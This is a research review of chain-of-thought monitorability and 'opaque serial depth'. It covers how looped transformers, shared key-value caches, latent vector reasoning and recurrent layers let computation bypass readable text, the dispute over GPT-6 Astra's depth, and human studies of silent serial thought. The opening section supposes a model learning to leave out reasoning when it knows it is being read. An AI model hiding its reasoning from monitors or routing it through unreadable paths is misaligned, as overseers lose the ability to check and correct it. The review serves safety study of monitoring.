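Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning may appear in its text. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning, or it may tend to write it out even when it could answer directly, as DeepSeek-R1 does on easy MMLU questions.

The difference between needing to write out reasoning and tending to do so matters for safety monitoring. The need comes from the limit on serial depth, which applies to any standard transformer. The tendency has no such basis, and training could weaken it, for example by penalising long chains of thought. A model could also learn to leave out reasoning that it doesn't need to write, especially if it knew that someone was reading it.

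Korbak and colleagues point out that even when a model needs to write out reasoning to do a task, the text could be unintelligible to people, or could contain only harmless parts of the reasoning while the model does the rest internally. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more of it internally.

Most experiments that edit chains of thought don't show whether a model needs to write out its reasoning or only tends to. If an edit changes the answer, the model used the text, but it might have been able to answer without it. Making the model answer without written steps tests need more directly, provided that the model tries its best and cannot reason unseen. By this test, the need to write depends on the model as much as on the task. GPT-5.6 Sol usually fails the question about Belgrade's airport when it has to answer at once, but GPT-6 Astra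 always gets it right. If Astra wrote out the steps for that question, it would be doing so without needing to, and a developer could not count on the next model doing the same.

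## Architectures that add serial depth without text

Korbak and colleagues, in their case for monitoring, argue that long serial reasoning in a standard transformer has to pass through the chain of thought, because text is the only path back to the lower layers. Other architectures add a second path. How much serial depth they add depends on how long a computation can run before the model has to write readable text, so researchers first needed a way to measure that length.

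### Counting the steps between readable tokens

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that does not pass through readable text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalize it by treating everything a model computes for a prompt as one large circuit, in which each pass feeds the next, and marking the points where readable text appears. The depth is the longest path between marked points in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size must stay polynomial in the number of parameters, because otherwise a giant lookup table would make any model look shallow.

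A small example shows how to count serial depth. Suppose a network takes one number, passes it through two layers of four units each, and returns one number. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and sets negative results to zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the products in pairs (two steps) and sets negative results to zero (one step). The output takes one step of multiplication and two of addition. The network does 24 multiplications, but its serial depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

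Nobody can search all possible circuits for a real model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from one good circuit. These are their results for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens:

| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 × log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 × log₂ T | 8,754 |
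| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Calculating such a bound by hand takes hours. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a program that does it in seconds, but its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some ways of rearranging the circuit.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a variant that allows more powerful gates. Any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one step, so a multiplication and the addition that follows it can often share a gate. For a standard transformer with full attention, the depth is roughly

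L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the width and S the number of tokens in the context. The logarithms come from adding up long lists of numbers in pairs, and the 17 covers smaller operations within each layer. In the earlier example of a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, and with a context of 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms are 13 and 17. The depth is therefore 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the context would add 80 steps and doubling the width 320, while doubling the number of layers would add another 6,880.

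The two methods give very different depths for Gemma 3 1B. Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490, so a depth figure means little unless the method is also stated. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that developers who keep their architectures secret should report their models' depth as a multiple of a public model's.

### Which tokens count as readable

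The result also depends on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that judgment to whoever does the calculation. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from the text alone, or whether training pushed the text to resemble human writing.

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training a model. Under it, a token counts as readable if the model first learned it from material that people can understand, such as text or code. The developer must not later add outputs that lack a meaning learned this way, make the model treat tokens as another kind of data, or adjust its weights by passing error signals back through the tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the text illegible.

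A low score therefore shows only that long reasoning has to pass through tokens that started out as language, not that anyone can follow the reasoning. The score's advantage is that developers can know it before training a model, whereas they can measure how well people or programs can monitor the model only after training.

Opaque depth can be measured for whole systems as well as single models. A model that summarises its own work in text, keeps written notes or exchanges written messages with other models has the same opaque depth as one forward pass. If it stores internal vectors and reads them back later, each link in the chain of stored vectors adds depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that if a model can repeatedly read from such a memory, process the contents and write them back, its numbers of layers and tokens don't limit its opaque depth.

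### Slow growth in open models

Sheffield and colleagues calculate that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Across open models, depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so doubling the active parameters would increase depth by only about a fifth.

They use this to project how depth will grow. Under a standard rule for efficient training, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training computation, so depth grows with the eighth root of training computation. If training computation rises fivefold each year, as it has in the past, depth rises by a factor of about 1.22 (5^(1/8)) each year and doubles every three to four years. If developers put more of the extra computation into data or reinforcement learning instead of larger models, depth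 will grow more slowly.

Two recent models have high serial depth scores. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two repeated normalisations in each of its 61 layers, and each adds 100 steps, for a total of 12,200. Each normalisation works on just 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't carry out any reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high score as a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3's depth comes from recurrent layers, which they consider a somewhat more genuine concern.

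### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth model, runs some or all of its layers several times before it outputs each token. The vector that leaves the last looped layer goes back into the first, and every loop uses the same weights. If the 80-layer model ran its whole stack twice, layer 20 could use a result from layer 60 of the first loop during the second, which is impossible in an ordinary forward pass. The model would have the serial depth of 160 layers, about 13,760 steps, while storing the weights of 80.

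| Model | Layers stored | Loops | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Huginn 3.5B | 8, of which 4 loop | Up to 64 | Up to 260 |

Huginn, from 2025, has two layers before the loop and two after it. Its developers randomly varied the number of loops during training, averaging 32, so that users could later choose how much computation to use. More than about eight loops made little difference on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but additional loops continued to improve results on school mathematics and programming. If Huginn's layers were as wide as those in the 80-layer example and its context as long, 260 layers would have a depth of about 22,400, more than any open model in Sheffield and colleagues' comparison.

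Larger models have used fewer loops so far. According to a research summary by Anthropic's Claude Fable in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), the largest looped model in the literature is Loopie, from July 2026, which has 20 billion parameters, uses about 2 billion of them per token and runs only two loops. In experiments with 318-million-parameter models, plain looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could be trained with up to 12. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

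Looping a model's layers adds computation but hardly any room for knowledge. *Beyond Parameters* (2025) measured the two separately and found that repeating layers barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its results on multi-step mathematics problems.

The number of loops can vary by token. Some designs include a small trained component that determines when to stop, so a hard token can get more layers than an easy one. Early exit, by contrast, can only remove layers. For models with a variable number of loops, Sheffield and colleagues consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure.

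### Sharing the cache between loops

The key-value cache determines whether looping multiplies the depth by a fixed number or lets it grow with every token. Usually each loop has its own cache entries, so the first loop at a new token reads what the first loop stored at earlier tokens, the second reads what the second stored, and so on. Results still move only up through the loops or forward to later tokens, so two loops give twice the depth of one, however long the text is.

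Storing separate cache entries for each loop takes a lot of memory, and the paper that introduced Huginn also describes a cache that loops share. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token but its cache holds only five sets of entries. The sixth loop overwrites the entries of the first, the seventh overwrites those of the second, and so on. At the next token, the first loop therefore reads entries that the sixth loop computed at the previous token.

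A result can now return to an earlier loop without passing through the text. It enters the first loop at one token, moves up to the sixth, then crosses to the first loop at the next token and starts again. Each token adds five loops to the path, so the path can run through about 5,000 loops over 1,000 tokens, although the model never runs more than ten for any one token. The tokens in between only have to provide positions, and their content could be irrelevant to the computation. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth in such a design would grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

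A model might not learn to use this path, even though the architecture provides it. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the model's two loops. This halved the cache memory, but the model did worse than with separate caches, so they didn't release that version.

### Vectors in place of words

Other designs carry a vector directly from the end of one pass to the start of the next. In Coconut, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, the model reasons by using its final vector as the input for the next pass instead of choosing a token, then returns to ordinary text for the answer. Each of these latent steps adds a full forward pass to the opaque path. For the 80-layer example, 1,000 latent steps give a depth of 1,000 × 6,880 = 6.88 million, about 400 times the highest figure among open models that reason in text.

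Several variants feed back something closer to a token. One feeds back an average of word vectors, weighted by the probability the model gave each word, so the model doesn't have to choose a single word. Another, abstract CoT, adds new tokens to the vocabulary and trains the model to reason with them, without assigning them any meaning in human language. Sheffield and colleagues count abstract CoT as opaque, although an abstract token carries no more information than a word. A measure based only on the number of bits passed between steps would give it as low an opacity score as ordinary text, even though people might find it very hard to follow.

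Wang, Cai and colleagues described the full-bandwidth transformer in August 2026. In this design, each pass starts from the embedding of the token just chosen, combined through learned weights with the model's final vector from the previous pass. The model still writes readable words, but its reasoning can return to layer 1 without passing through them. This opaque path can run through every token in the context, which would mean about 900 million steps for 131,072 tokens in the 80-layer example.

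In tests on a one-billion-parameter model, this feedback shortened the written reasoning on mathematics problems, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The shortening disappeared after the model was trained to follow instructions. The researchers also didn't check whether extra ordinary layers would have shortened the text as much, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning moved from the words into the vectors.

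Text diffusion models write many tokens at once and revise them over several rounds. If only tokens pass from one round to the next, and those tokens count as readable, the serial depth is that of a single round. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes vectors between rounds, so its serial depth accumulates across rounds. Even when only tokens are passed, Sheffield and colleagues expect the half-finished texts to be harder to follow than reasoning written from left to right.

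### Recurrent layers that can work in pairs

A recurrent layer replaces attention with a fixed-size state that it updates after every token. Sheffield and colleagues find that Mamba and gated DeltaNet, two modern types of recurrent layer, increase depth only moderately, although updating the state seems like it should add one step of depth per token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for recurrent networks does grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

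The difference comes from the form of the update. An older recurrent network such as the LSTM applies a non-linear function to the previous state at each update, so the only known general method is to go through the tokens in order. Mamba and DeltaNet only multiply the old state by one quantity and add another, and two such updates combine into one of the same kind. For example, doubling a number and adding 3, then multiplying by 5 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 10 and adding 16. A computer can combine the two steps before it knows the starting number.

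Updates of this form can therefore be combined in pairs, like the moves of the cups, so 131,072 tokens take 17 rounds. Combining Mamba's updates takes less computation than combining DeltaNet's, which multiply the state by a whole matrix. When these models generate text, they usually carry their state forward one token at a time. Opaque serial depth doesn't count these sequential steps because it is the depth of the shallowest circuit that gives the same result, and combining the updates in pairs gives a shallower circuit.

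### What extra depth costs in training

The designs that add the most depth lose the transformer's ability to train on all positions of a text at once. The table applies Sheffield and colleagues' method to the 80-layer example.

| Design | Depth over 1,000 tokens of reasoning | Order of work in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 6,880 | All positions at once |
| Two loops with separate caches | 13,760 | All positions at once, one loop after the other |
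| Mamba or DeltaNet layers | Moderately higher than standard | Positions combined in pairs |
| Continuous latent chain | 6.88 million | One latent step at a time |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 6.88 million | One token at a time, if training follows the design exactly |

Looping with separate caches keeps the parallelism, because the second loop at any position needs only results from the first loop and from earlier layers of the second. Looping saves memory for weights, but each loop takes as much arithmetic as the same number of new layers, and training has to backpropagate through all the loops.

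Looping may also make better use of a given amount of computation, though estimates vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*, reports that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The SMELT experiments of September 2026, with models of up to 54 billion parameters, found a much smaller saving of 6.8% to 18% in training. They kept computation per token, total parameters and cache size about the same in looped and ordinary models, so their figure is the better guide to the effect of looping itself.

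A latent chain is harder to train than a written one of the same length. A model has to generate either kind in order, but once a written chain exists, its tokens are fixed, and training can process them all in one parallel pass. The vectors in a latent chain change whenever the weights do, so training has to recompute them in order. A shared cache causes the same problem if training reproduces it exactly, because early loops at one token can't run until late loops at the previous token finish.

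This drawback has kept most large models close to the standard design, but it may matter less in the future. Reinforcement learning already requires models to generate long answers token by token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that recurrent designs become more practical as developers shift computation from training on existing text to reinforcement learning.

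### Written and latent steps compared

A transformer that loops log₂ n times on a prompt of n tokens, or 17 times for 131,072 tokens, can follow the ball under five cups, because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for this task is a looped transformer. If it instead writes log₂ n tokens, the theorems on written steps show that it can still solve only problems in TC0, so it can't do this task unless TC0 equals NC1.

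The loops are more powerful than written tokens because each loop updates the vectors at every position, so the model can combine thousands of pairs of moves at once. A written token adds only one position and about 18 bits of information.

The advantage of looping shrinks as the number of steps grows. A polynomial number of written tokens is enough for every problem in P, and a polynomial number of loops can't go beyond P, because an ordinary program could simulate them in polynomial time. Writing tokens also gives the model more memory, since each token adds a position that stays available. A looped model overwrites the same vectors and needs filler tokens if it needs more memory.

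Continuous latent chains add a position at each step, as written reasoning does, but each position can hold much more information than a written token. In a search through a network, a wide enough vector could in principle mark every point reached so far, letting the model follow all the connections from those points in one step. If no point is more than ten connections from the start, ten latent steps would be enough, whereas a written search might have to list hundreds of points one by one. However, a chain of vectors lacks the protection against small errors that Nye and colleagues attributed to writing definite symbols.

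### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Most published looped models are small, but a leading commercial model may also be looped. In September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, in which information passes through the same block several times.

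Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. He wrote that "the depth of the computation graph" in Astra and OpenAI's other leading models differs from GPT-4's by no more than a factor of two. OpenAI has confirmed nothing else about Astra's depth, and it has not said publicly whether the model loops, how many times, or what happens to its cache. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping, which would imply that Astra loops, but Kahn is paraphrasing them, not quoting them. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still attributed the looping only to "some reporting".

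A looped transformer still produces a token after its last loop, and it can write a chain of thought like any other model. Looping increases how much computation the model can do between two tokens. The claim in Kahn's article that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer is therefore wrong for the designs described above.

Pachocki's statement could describe a model that runs its layers two or more times, or one that simply has more layers. GPT-4, released in March 2023, is also an old reference point. Sheffield and colleagues think that OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. One doubling of depth since GPT-4 would match their projection of one every three to four years, although the depth of open models has mostly not grown that fast. *How concerned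 should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives a guess of three or four loops for Astra, assuming that a single loop is shallower than GPT-4.

Greenblatt welcomed the openness about depth but pointed out that Astra might have a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether a little extra training would let the model use more loops well, and whether the new design makes it natural to build much deeper models later. With an ordinary transformer, the developer would have to train new layers to add depth.

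Results from smaller models are mixed. Huginn worked with 64 loops, although its training had rarely used that many. In other experiments, performance became unpredictable once the number of loops exceeded the number used in training. The small loop counts in Loopie and Nanbeige suggest that two loops are currently the efficient choice, but nobody has published a test of many loops in a model of Astra's size. Some critics worry more about the example Astra sets than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and asked him to help create an industry standard.

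Even doubling the depth might matter. In the research on no-CoT time horizons, a model needed only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If that held in general, twice the layers would raise the horizon roughly sixfold, not far from the eightfold or ninefold increase on competition mathematics between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. But the estimate comes from comparing open models that also differ in ways other than depth, and the research reports little confidence in the exact number. Repeating existing layers probably also helps less than adding new ones.

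Researchers also haven't agreed on the level at which depth becomes a problem. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed that a model primarily reasons in text if no hidden path exceeds 100,000 serial operations. He counted about 400 operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, so his threshold would allow 250 loops. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives GPT-3, with its 96 layers, a depth of about 8,000, which would allow only 12 loops. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, argues that a limit on depth gives real assurance only if it is very low, and says the circuit complexity experts he has asked agree.

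OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but could largely be greater depth. Looping may not be the explanation, because more capable models often write less simply by making fewer mistakes and backtracking less. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and few people would conclude from this that Sol hides its reasoning. Pachocki also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. If Astra has loops, OpenAI could test these explanations by running the same trained model with different numbers of loops and comparing how much of its reasoning appears in the text.

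If "the depth of the computation graph" in Pachocki's statement refers to everything Astra computes between readable tokens over a whole response, the statement rules out a hidden path that grows with the length of the text. If it refers only to the layers that run for a single token, a model with a shared cache could satisfy the statement and still have such a path. Astra's long lead on calculations without written steps would fit a shared cache, better training, or a modest increase in depth, and there is no direct evidence that Astra's loops share a cache.

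## Human studies of serial thought, and how models differ

People can work on a problem silently for as long as they like before they answer. Looped and latent designs are meant to give transformers a similar ability. Psychologists have studied the human ability for decades, mostly by timing people's answers.

### Response times that grow with the work

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of drawings of unfamiliar objects. Each object consisted of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half of the pairs showed the same object from different angles, and the other half showed two objects that were mirror images of each other, so people couldn't answer by looking for a part that only one object had. Each person judged 1,600 pairs, pulling one lever for "same" and another for "different".

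When two matching objects had the same orientation, people took about one second to recognize that they matched. The time rose linearly with the angle between the objects, reaching four to six seconds at 180 degrees, depending on the person. This corresponds to turning the object at about 60 degrees per second, and everyone reported imagining it turn. Only 3.2% of the answers were wrong. People handled larger angles by taking longer, which a transformer can't do when it has to answer in one pass.

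A fixed number of steps can't easily explain why response time rises in a straight line with the angle of rotation, though this doesn't prove that the brain turns something like a picture. Each small turn could still involve many neurons working in parallel, so response time is a better guide to the number of serial steps than to the total amount of work. People were at most 20% faster when they knew the axis and direction of the turn in advance, so Shepard and Metzler tentatively attributed about 80% of a typical response time to the rotation itself rather than to choosing a strategy.

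People can also do this work before they need the result. In later experiments with rotated letters and digits, people who knew one second in advance which character would appear, and at what angle, answered in about 0.4 seconds at every angle. They said they had imagined the rotated character and then checked whether the one that appeared matched it. They had therefore prepared an intermediate result and held it as an image, without having to put it into words.

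According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence of mental rotation suggested that analog representations, which can vary continuously, play an important role in thinking. The encyclopedia describes this as a difficulty, though not necessarily an insurmountable one, for early cognitive scientists, who thought of the mind as a digital computer.

### Passing a result to the next step

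People find it hard to use the result of one simple operation in another. Sackur and Dehaene (2009), in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations*, asked people to add two to a digit or subtract two from it, and then compare the result with five. A simple computer program would finish the arithmetic before starting the comparison, but people followed this order only approximately. They seemed to start the comparison early, using the original digit at first. With 4 + 2, for example, the early comparison would point towards "smaller", because 4 is less than 5, although the correct answer is "larger".

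Sackur and Dehaene found that people could carry out either of two operations on a digit they hadn't consciously seen, but couldn't chain the two. They concluded that chaining is slow, takes effort and depends on conscious control.

Passing the result of one mental step to the next also takes time. In *The cost of serially chaining two cognitive operations*, Fan, Singh and colleagues (2011) had people do two tasks in a row, and compared cases where the second task used the result of the first with cases where the tasks were independent. People were slower when the tasks formed a chain, and their times varied more. This delay adds to the more general difficulty people have in doing two tasks at once or in quick succession, which Sigman and Dehaene (2006) studied in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*.

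Prystawski and Goodman (2025), in *Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models*, tested longer chains. They told people about a machine with five lights in a row, where each pair of neighbouring lights was either always in the same state or always in opposite states. People learned about one pair at a time, then predicted the state of any light from that of any other. A diagram showed which lights were neighbours, but people had to remember how each pair behaved. The analysis covered 162 people, half of whom had five seconds per question, and excluded anyone who admitted taking notes.

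Without a time limit, people took about 1.7 seconds longer for pairs that weren't neighbours, and they made more mistakes when the lights were further apart. Prystawski and Goodman had expected people under time pressure to stop chaining and guess. Instead, the time limit also reduced accuracy for neighbouring lights, which suggests that people still went through the steps but made more errors at each one. An error flips the predicted state, so two errors cancel out. If the chance of an error at each step is p, the chance of a correct answer after n steps is

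½ × (1 + (1 − 2p)^n).

The table shows how quickly small errors add up:

| Chance of an error per step | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% correct | 82% | 76% | 70% |
| 30% | 70% correct | 58% | 53% | 51% |

Prystawski and Goodman accounted for the effect of time pressure with small eight-layer transformers by reading out each step's answer from an earlier layer. But these transformers output the state of each light along the way, so they are a better model of a single step than of how people silently pass results from one step to the next.

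People could chain separately learned links without writing anything down, unlike the models that Balesni and colleagues trained on invented facts. The comparison is loose because the people could see a diagram and had far fewer facts to remember.

In longer calculations, memory becomes a major source of errors. Graham Hitch, in *The Role of Short-Term Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic* (1978), read out sums such as 325 + 46 for people to solve in their heads. They broke each sum into steps, such as adding the units and remembering the carry. They tended to forget an intermediate result if they didn't use it straight away, and they also forgot parts of the original numbers. They made fewer errors when they could write down each digit of the answer as soon as they worked it out.

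With practice, people can do some steps in parallel. *Parallel and serial processes in number-to-quantity conversion* reports that skilled readers of multi-digit numbers process the digits in parallel at most stages, including when they identify the tens and units digits. The number of successive steps a task requires therefore depends partly on training, in both people and transformers.

### Slow neurons and feedback loops

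A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and people can recognise a picture in about half a second. Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard concluded from this in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) that the brain has time for only about a hundred successive steps in such tasks, so it must do a great deal in parallel. A transformer's forward pass also has relatively few successive steps, with an enormous amount of work in each.

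The 100-step estimate applies only to quick responses. For harder problems, the brain can take more steps because its later areas send signals back to earlier ones. A standard transformer has no such feedback within a single pass.

Kohitij Kar and colleagues (2019) found evidence that even object recognition sometimes needs this feedback. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior*, they selected images that people and monkeys recognised easily but an artificial network without loops often got wrong. They recorded from the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. For these images, the object could be identified from the recordings about 30 milliseconds later than for images the network also recognised. That delay is long enough for about six more steps, at five milliseconds per neuron.

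Networks without loops also predicted the later part of the brain's response less well than the earlier part. Deeper networks did better, and so did a shallow network with loops. We would expect this if the extra time provides extra depth, since running a few layers repeatedly is much like having more layers. But the experiment didn't block the feedback connections, so it doesn't prove that they caused the delay.

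### Inner speech as a chain of thought

Many people experience their thinking as an inner voice, and a model's written reasoning can look like a transcript of one. *Private speech* (2026) draws this parallel but says only that both are "at least superficially" forms of thinking through language. *Ctrl + Alt + Inner Speech* (2025) proposes that inner speech is the main support for the stepwise thinking that programming requires, at least in most people. The paper bases this theory on earlier research, reports no new experiments, and allows for non-verbal routes to such thinking.

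Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024) that people can reason without language. They review studies of people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some of these people can hardly produce or understand a sentence but can still solve arithmetic and logic problems or play chess. This suggests that people don't depend on inner speech to reason through many steps in the way a standard transformer depends on its text.

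In a 2005 study, Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men who had great difficulty with grammar. The men couldn't reliably use word order to work out who had done what to whom, but they could solve calculations with brackets and subtraction problems, in which the order of the numbers matters.

Brain imaging also suggests that the brain handles language and reasoning separately. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, describes two brain networks. One, in the left frontal and temporal areas, responds selectively to language. The other, called the multiple-demand network, is active during mathematics, inductive reasoning and unfamiliar problems. Arthur also cites Kean and colleagues' 2026 study of people with aphasia as evidence that logical reasoning doesn't depend on natural language.

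The aphasia studies don't rule out every role for language. The patients had learned arithmetic and logic using language before they fell ill, and some inner speech may survive when a person can't speak aloud. Varley's patients also worked with written numerals, so their results show that people can calculate without sentences, but not how much they rely on written symbols.

Healthy people differ in how much inner speech they report. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan, in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), compared 46 adults who reported little of it with 47 who reported a lot. Those who reported little were worse at remembering words and at judging whether words rhyme. They were just as good at switching between tasks, although earlier researchers had linked this skill to silent self-instruction. The study is weaker evidence about reasoning than the work on aphasia, because it grouped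 people by self-report and none of its tasks required a long chain of reasoning.

These findings suggest that inner speech is a useful memory aid for many people but isn't necessary for serial thought. Silently repeating "carry one" can stop a person from forgetting the carry, the kind of problem Hitch observed, but the person could also picture the digit or hold up a finger. A standard transformer has no such alternatives, because it can return a result to its first layer only by producing a token. In this respect, a model's chain of thought is more like the brain's feedback connections than like inner speech, which is only one of the things those connections can support.

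### Human seconds and model tokens

People and models might need to think longest about the same problems, even if they solve them differently. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* by comparing how long people took to answer with how many reasoning tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote. The researchers counted tokens because a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the difficulty of the problem, as the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking* explains.

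There were seven tasks. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give details of six, with arithmetic in digits and in words counted as two:

| Task | Problems | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, in digits and in words | 168 | 60 |
| Syllogisms | 32 | 24 |
| Judging whether statements are consistent | 20 | 84 |
| Inferring relations, such as who is taller | 84 | 310 |
| Intuitive judgements about causes | 144 | 58 |

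The seventh consisted of ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

Within a task, the correlation between human time and model tokens averaged 0.57, so token counts accounted for about a third of the variation in human time between problems (0.57² = 0.32). Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97, with arithmetic taking the least time and fewest tokens and ARC the most of both. The second correlation compares only seven averages, which hide most of the differences between individual problems, so it is less impressive than it looks. Five other open reasoning models gave similar results.

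Some of the match may come from the length of the questions. Arthur gave 120 people a total of 160 items, each with the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The better explanation is that his phone rang, and the other is that he jumped up in front of everyone. People took longer on longer items, with a correlation of 0.67 between length and time.

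After Arthur corrected for length, the correlations between the time people took and the number of tokens models used ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, had a correlation of 0.20, and its difference from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 could easily be due to chance. Averaging many runs of the same model raised the correlation, from 0.41 to 0.55 for gpt-oss-20b. People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 82.5% of the time on items DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of the time on items it got wrong.

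Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, tested whether the models needed the reasoning tokens by varying how much reasoning gpt-oss-120b wrote, including a condition with none. On five of six tasks, accuracy hardly changed. If a model gets the same answers without writing out its reasoning, the length of its usual chain can't measure how many serial steps it has to write out. The model may just tend to write more about problems that look hard, a habit that Vankov and colleagues think comes from training examples in which harder problems have longer solutions.

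In a sample of 12 sums, Vankov and colleagues also found that the model wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit numbers, while people took longer with two-digit numbers. Hu and Wang examined arithmetic more closely in two gpt-oss models. They varied the difficulty of problems in four ways, including the number of digits and whether there was a carry. In 47 of 48 comparisons between easier and harder versions, the models wrote more for the harder one, so the number of tokens does reflect difficulty to some extent.

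Hu and Wang also found that the models matched people about equally well at low, medium and high reasoning effort. We can conclude little from this, because the setting barely changed the length of the chains on many problems. They cite a more informative result from Yueqing Hu and colleagues, who found that models trained to imitate the chains of reasoning models matched human times much less well than the originals did, with an average correlation of 0.34 compared with 0.64. Copying the style of long reasoning is therefore not enough to produce as close a match.

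People and models also differ in when they give up. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data on ARC puzzles, where the correlation between human time and model tokens was only 0.16 to 0.30. Among people who tried the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones. Some people who failed had stopped early, as the fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 grid changes, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter.

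The models showed the opposite pattern, with chains typically more than twice as long when the answer was wrong. Wrong answers are more common on hard puzzles, which explains part of this, but a difference remained when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. The failed chains also contained more expressions of doubt than successful chains of similar length. The contrast was less clear on a task about relations between objects, where each model made only five to eight errors. The extra tokens in failed attempts may reflect unproductive searching, which is another reason not to treat a chain's length as the number of steps a problem requires.

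People and models can also take different kinds of steps. The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think* describes a comparison of 17 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. People more often commented on their own strategy, moved to a more abstract description or changed how they represented the problem, while the models tended to write long, repetitive chains of reasoning. But thinking aloud may change how people think, and it records only what they can put into words.

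In another letter about the study, Dujmović objected that two systems can show the same pattern of difficulty without working in the same way. De Varda and colleagues accept this and claim only that problems take similar effort for people and models, not that both use the same algorithm. De Varda suspects that the models' real computations are not in language, because their reasoning chains often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

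Written reasoning seems to make some of the models' judgements more like people's. In *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) used a task in which people and models gathered uncertain evidence and then drew a conclusion from it. Extended reasoning made the models much better at drawing conclusions. This is evidence about the quality of their decisions, but it provides little information about how many steps took place in sequence.

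### Silent time, exact memory and parallel work

People in the rotation experiment could hold a partly turned object in mind and keep turning it until it matched. A standard transformer would have to describe the partly turned object in tokens before the same layers could work on it again. Describing a picture that a person can update as a whole may take many tokens.

Models have a large memory advantage over people. The text in a model's context stays unchanged, and the model can attend to all of it when producing each new token, although it sometimes attends to the wrong part. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026) gives this advantage as a reason to expect models to do better than people who see a statement and a question one after the other. The two reasoning models in the comparison, o1-mini and GPT-5, were more accurate than people even when people could see both at once.

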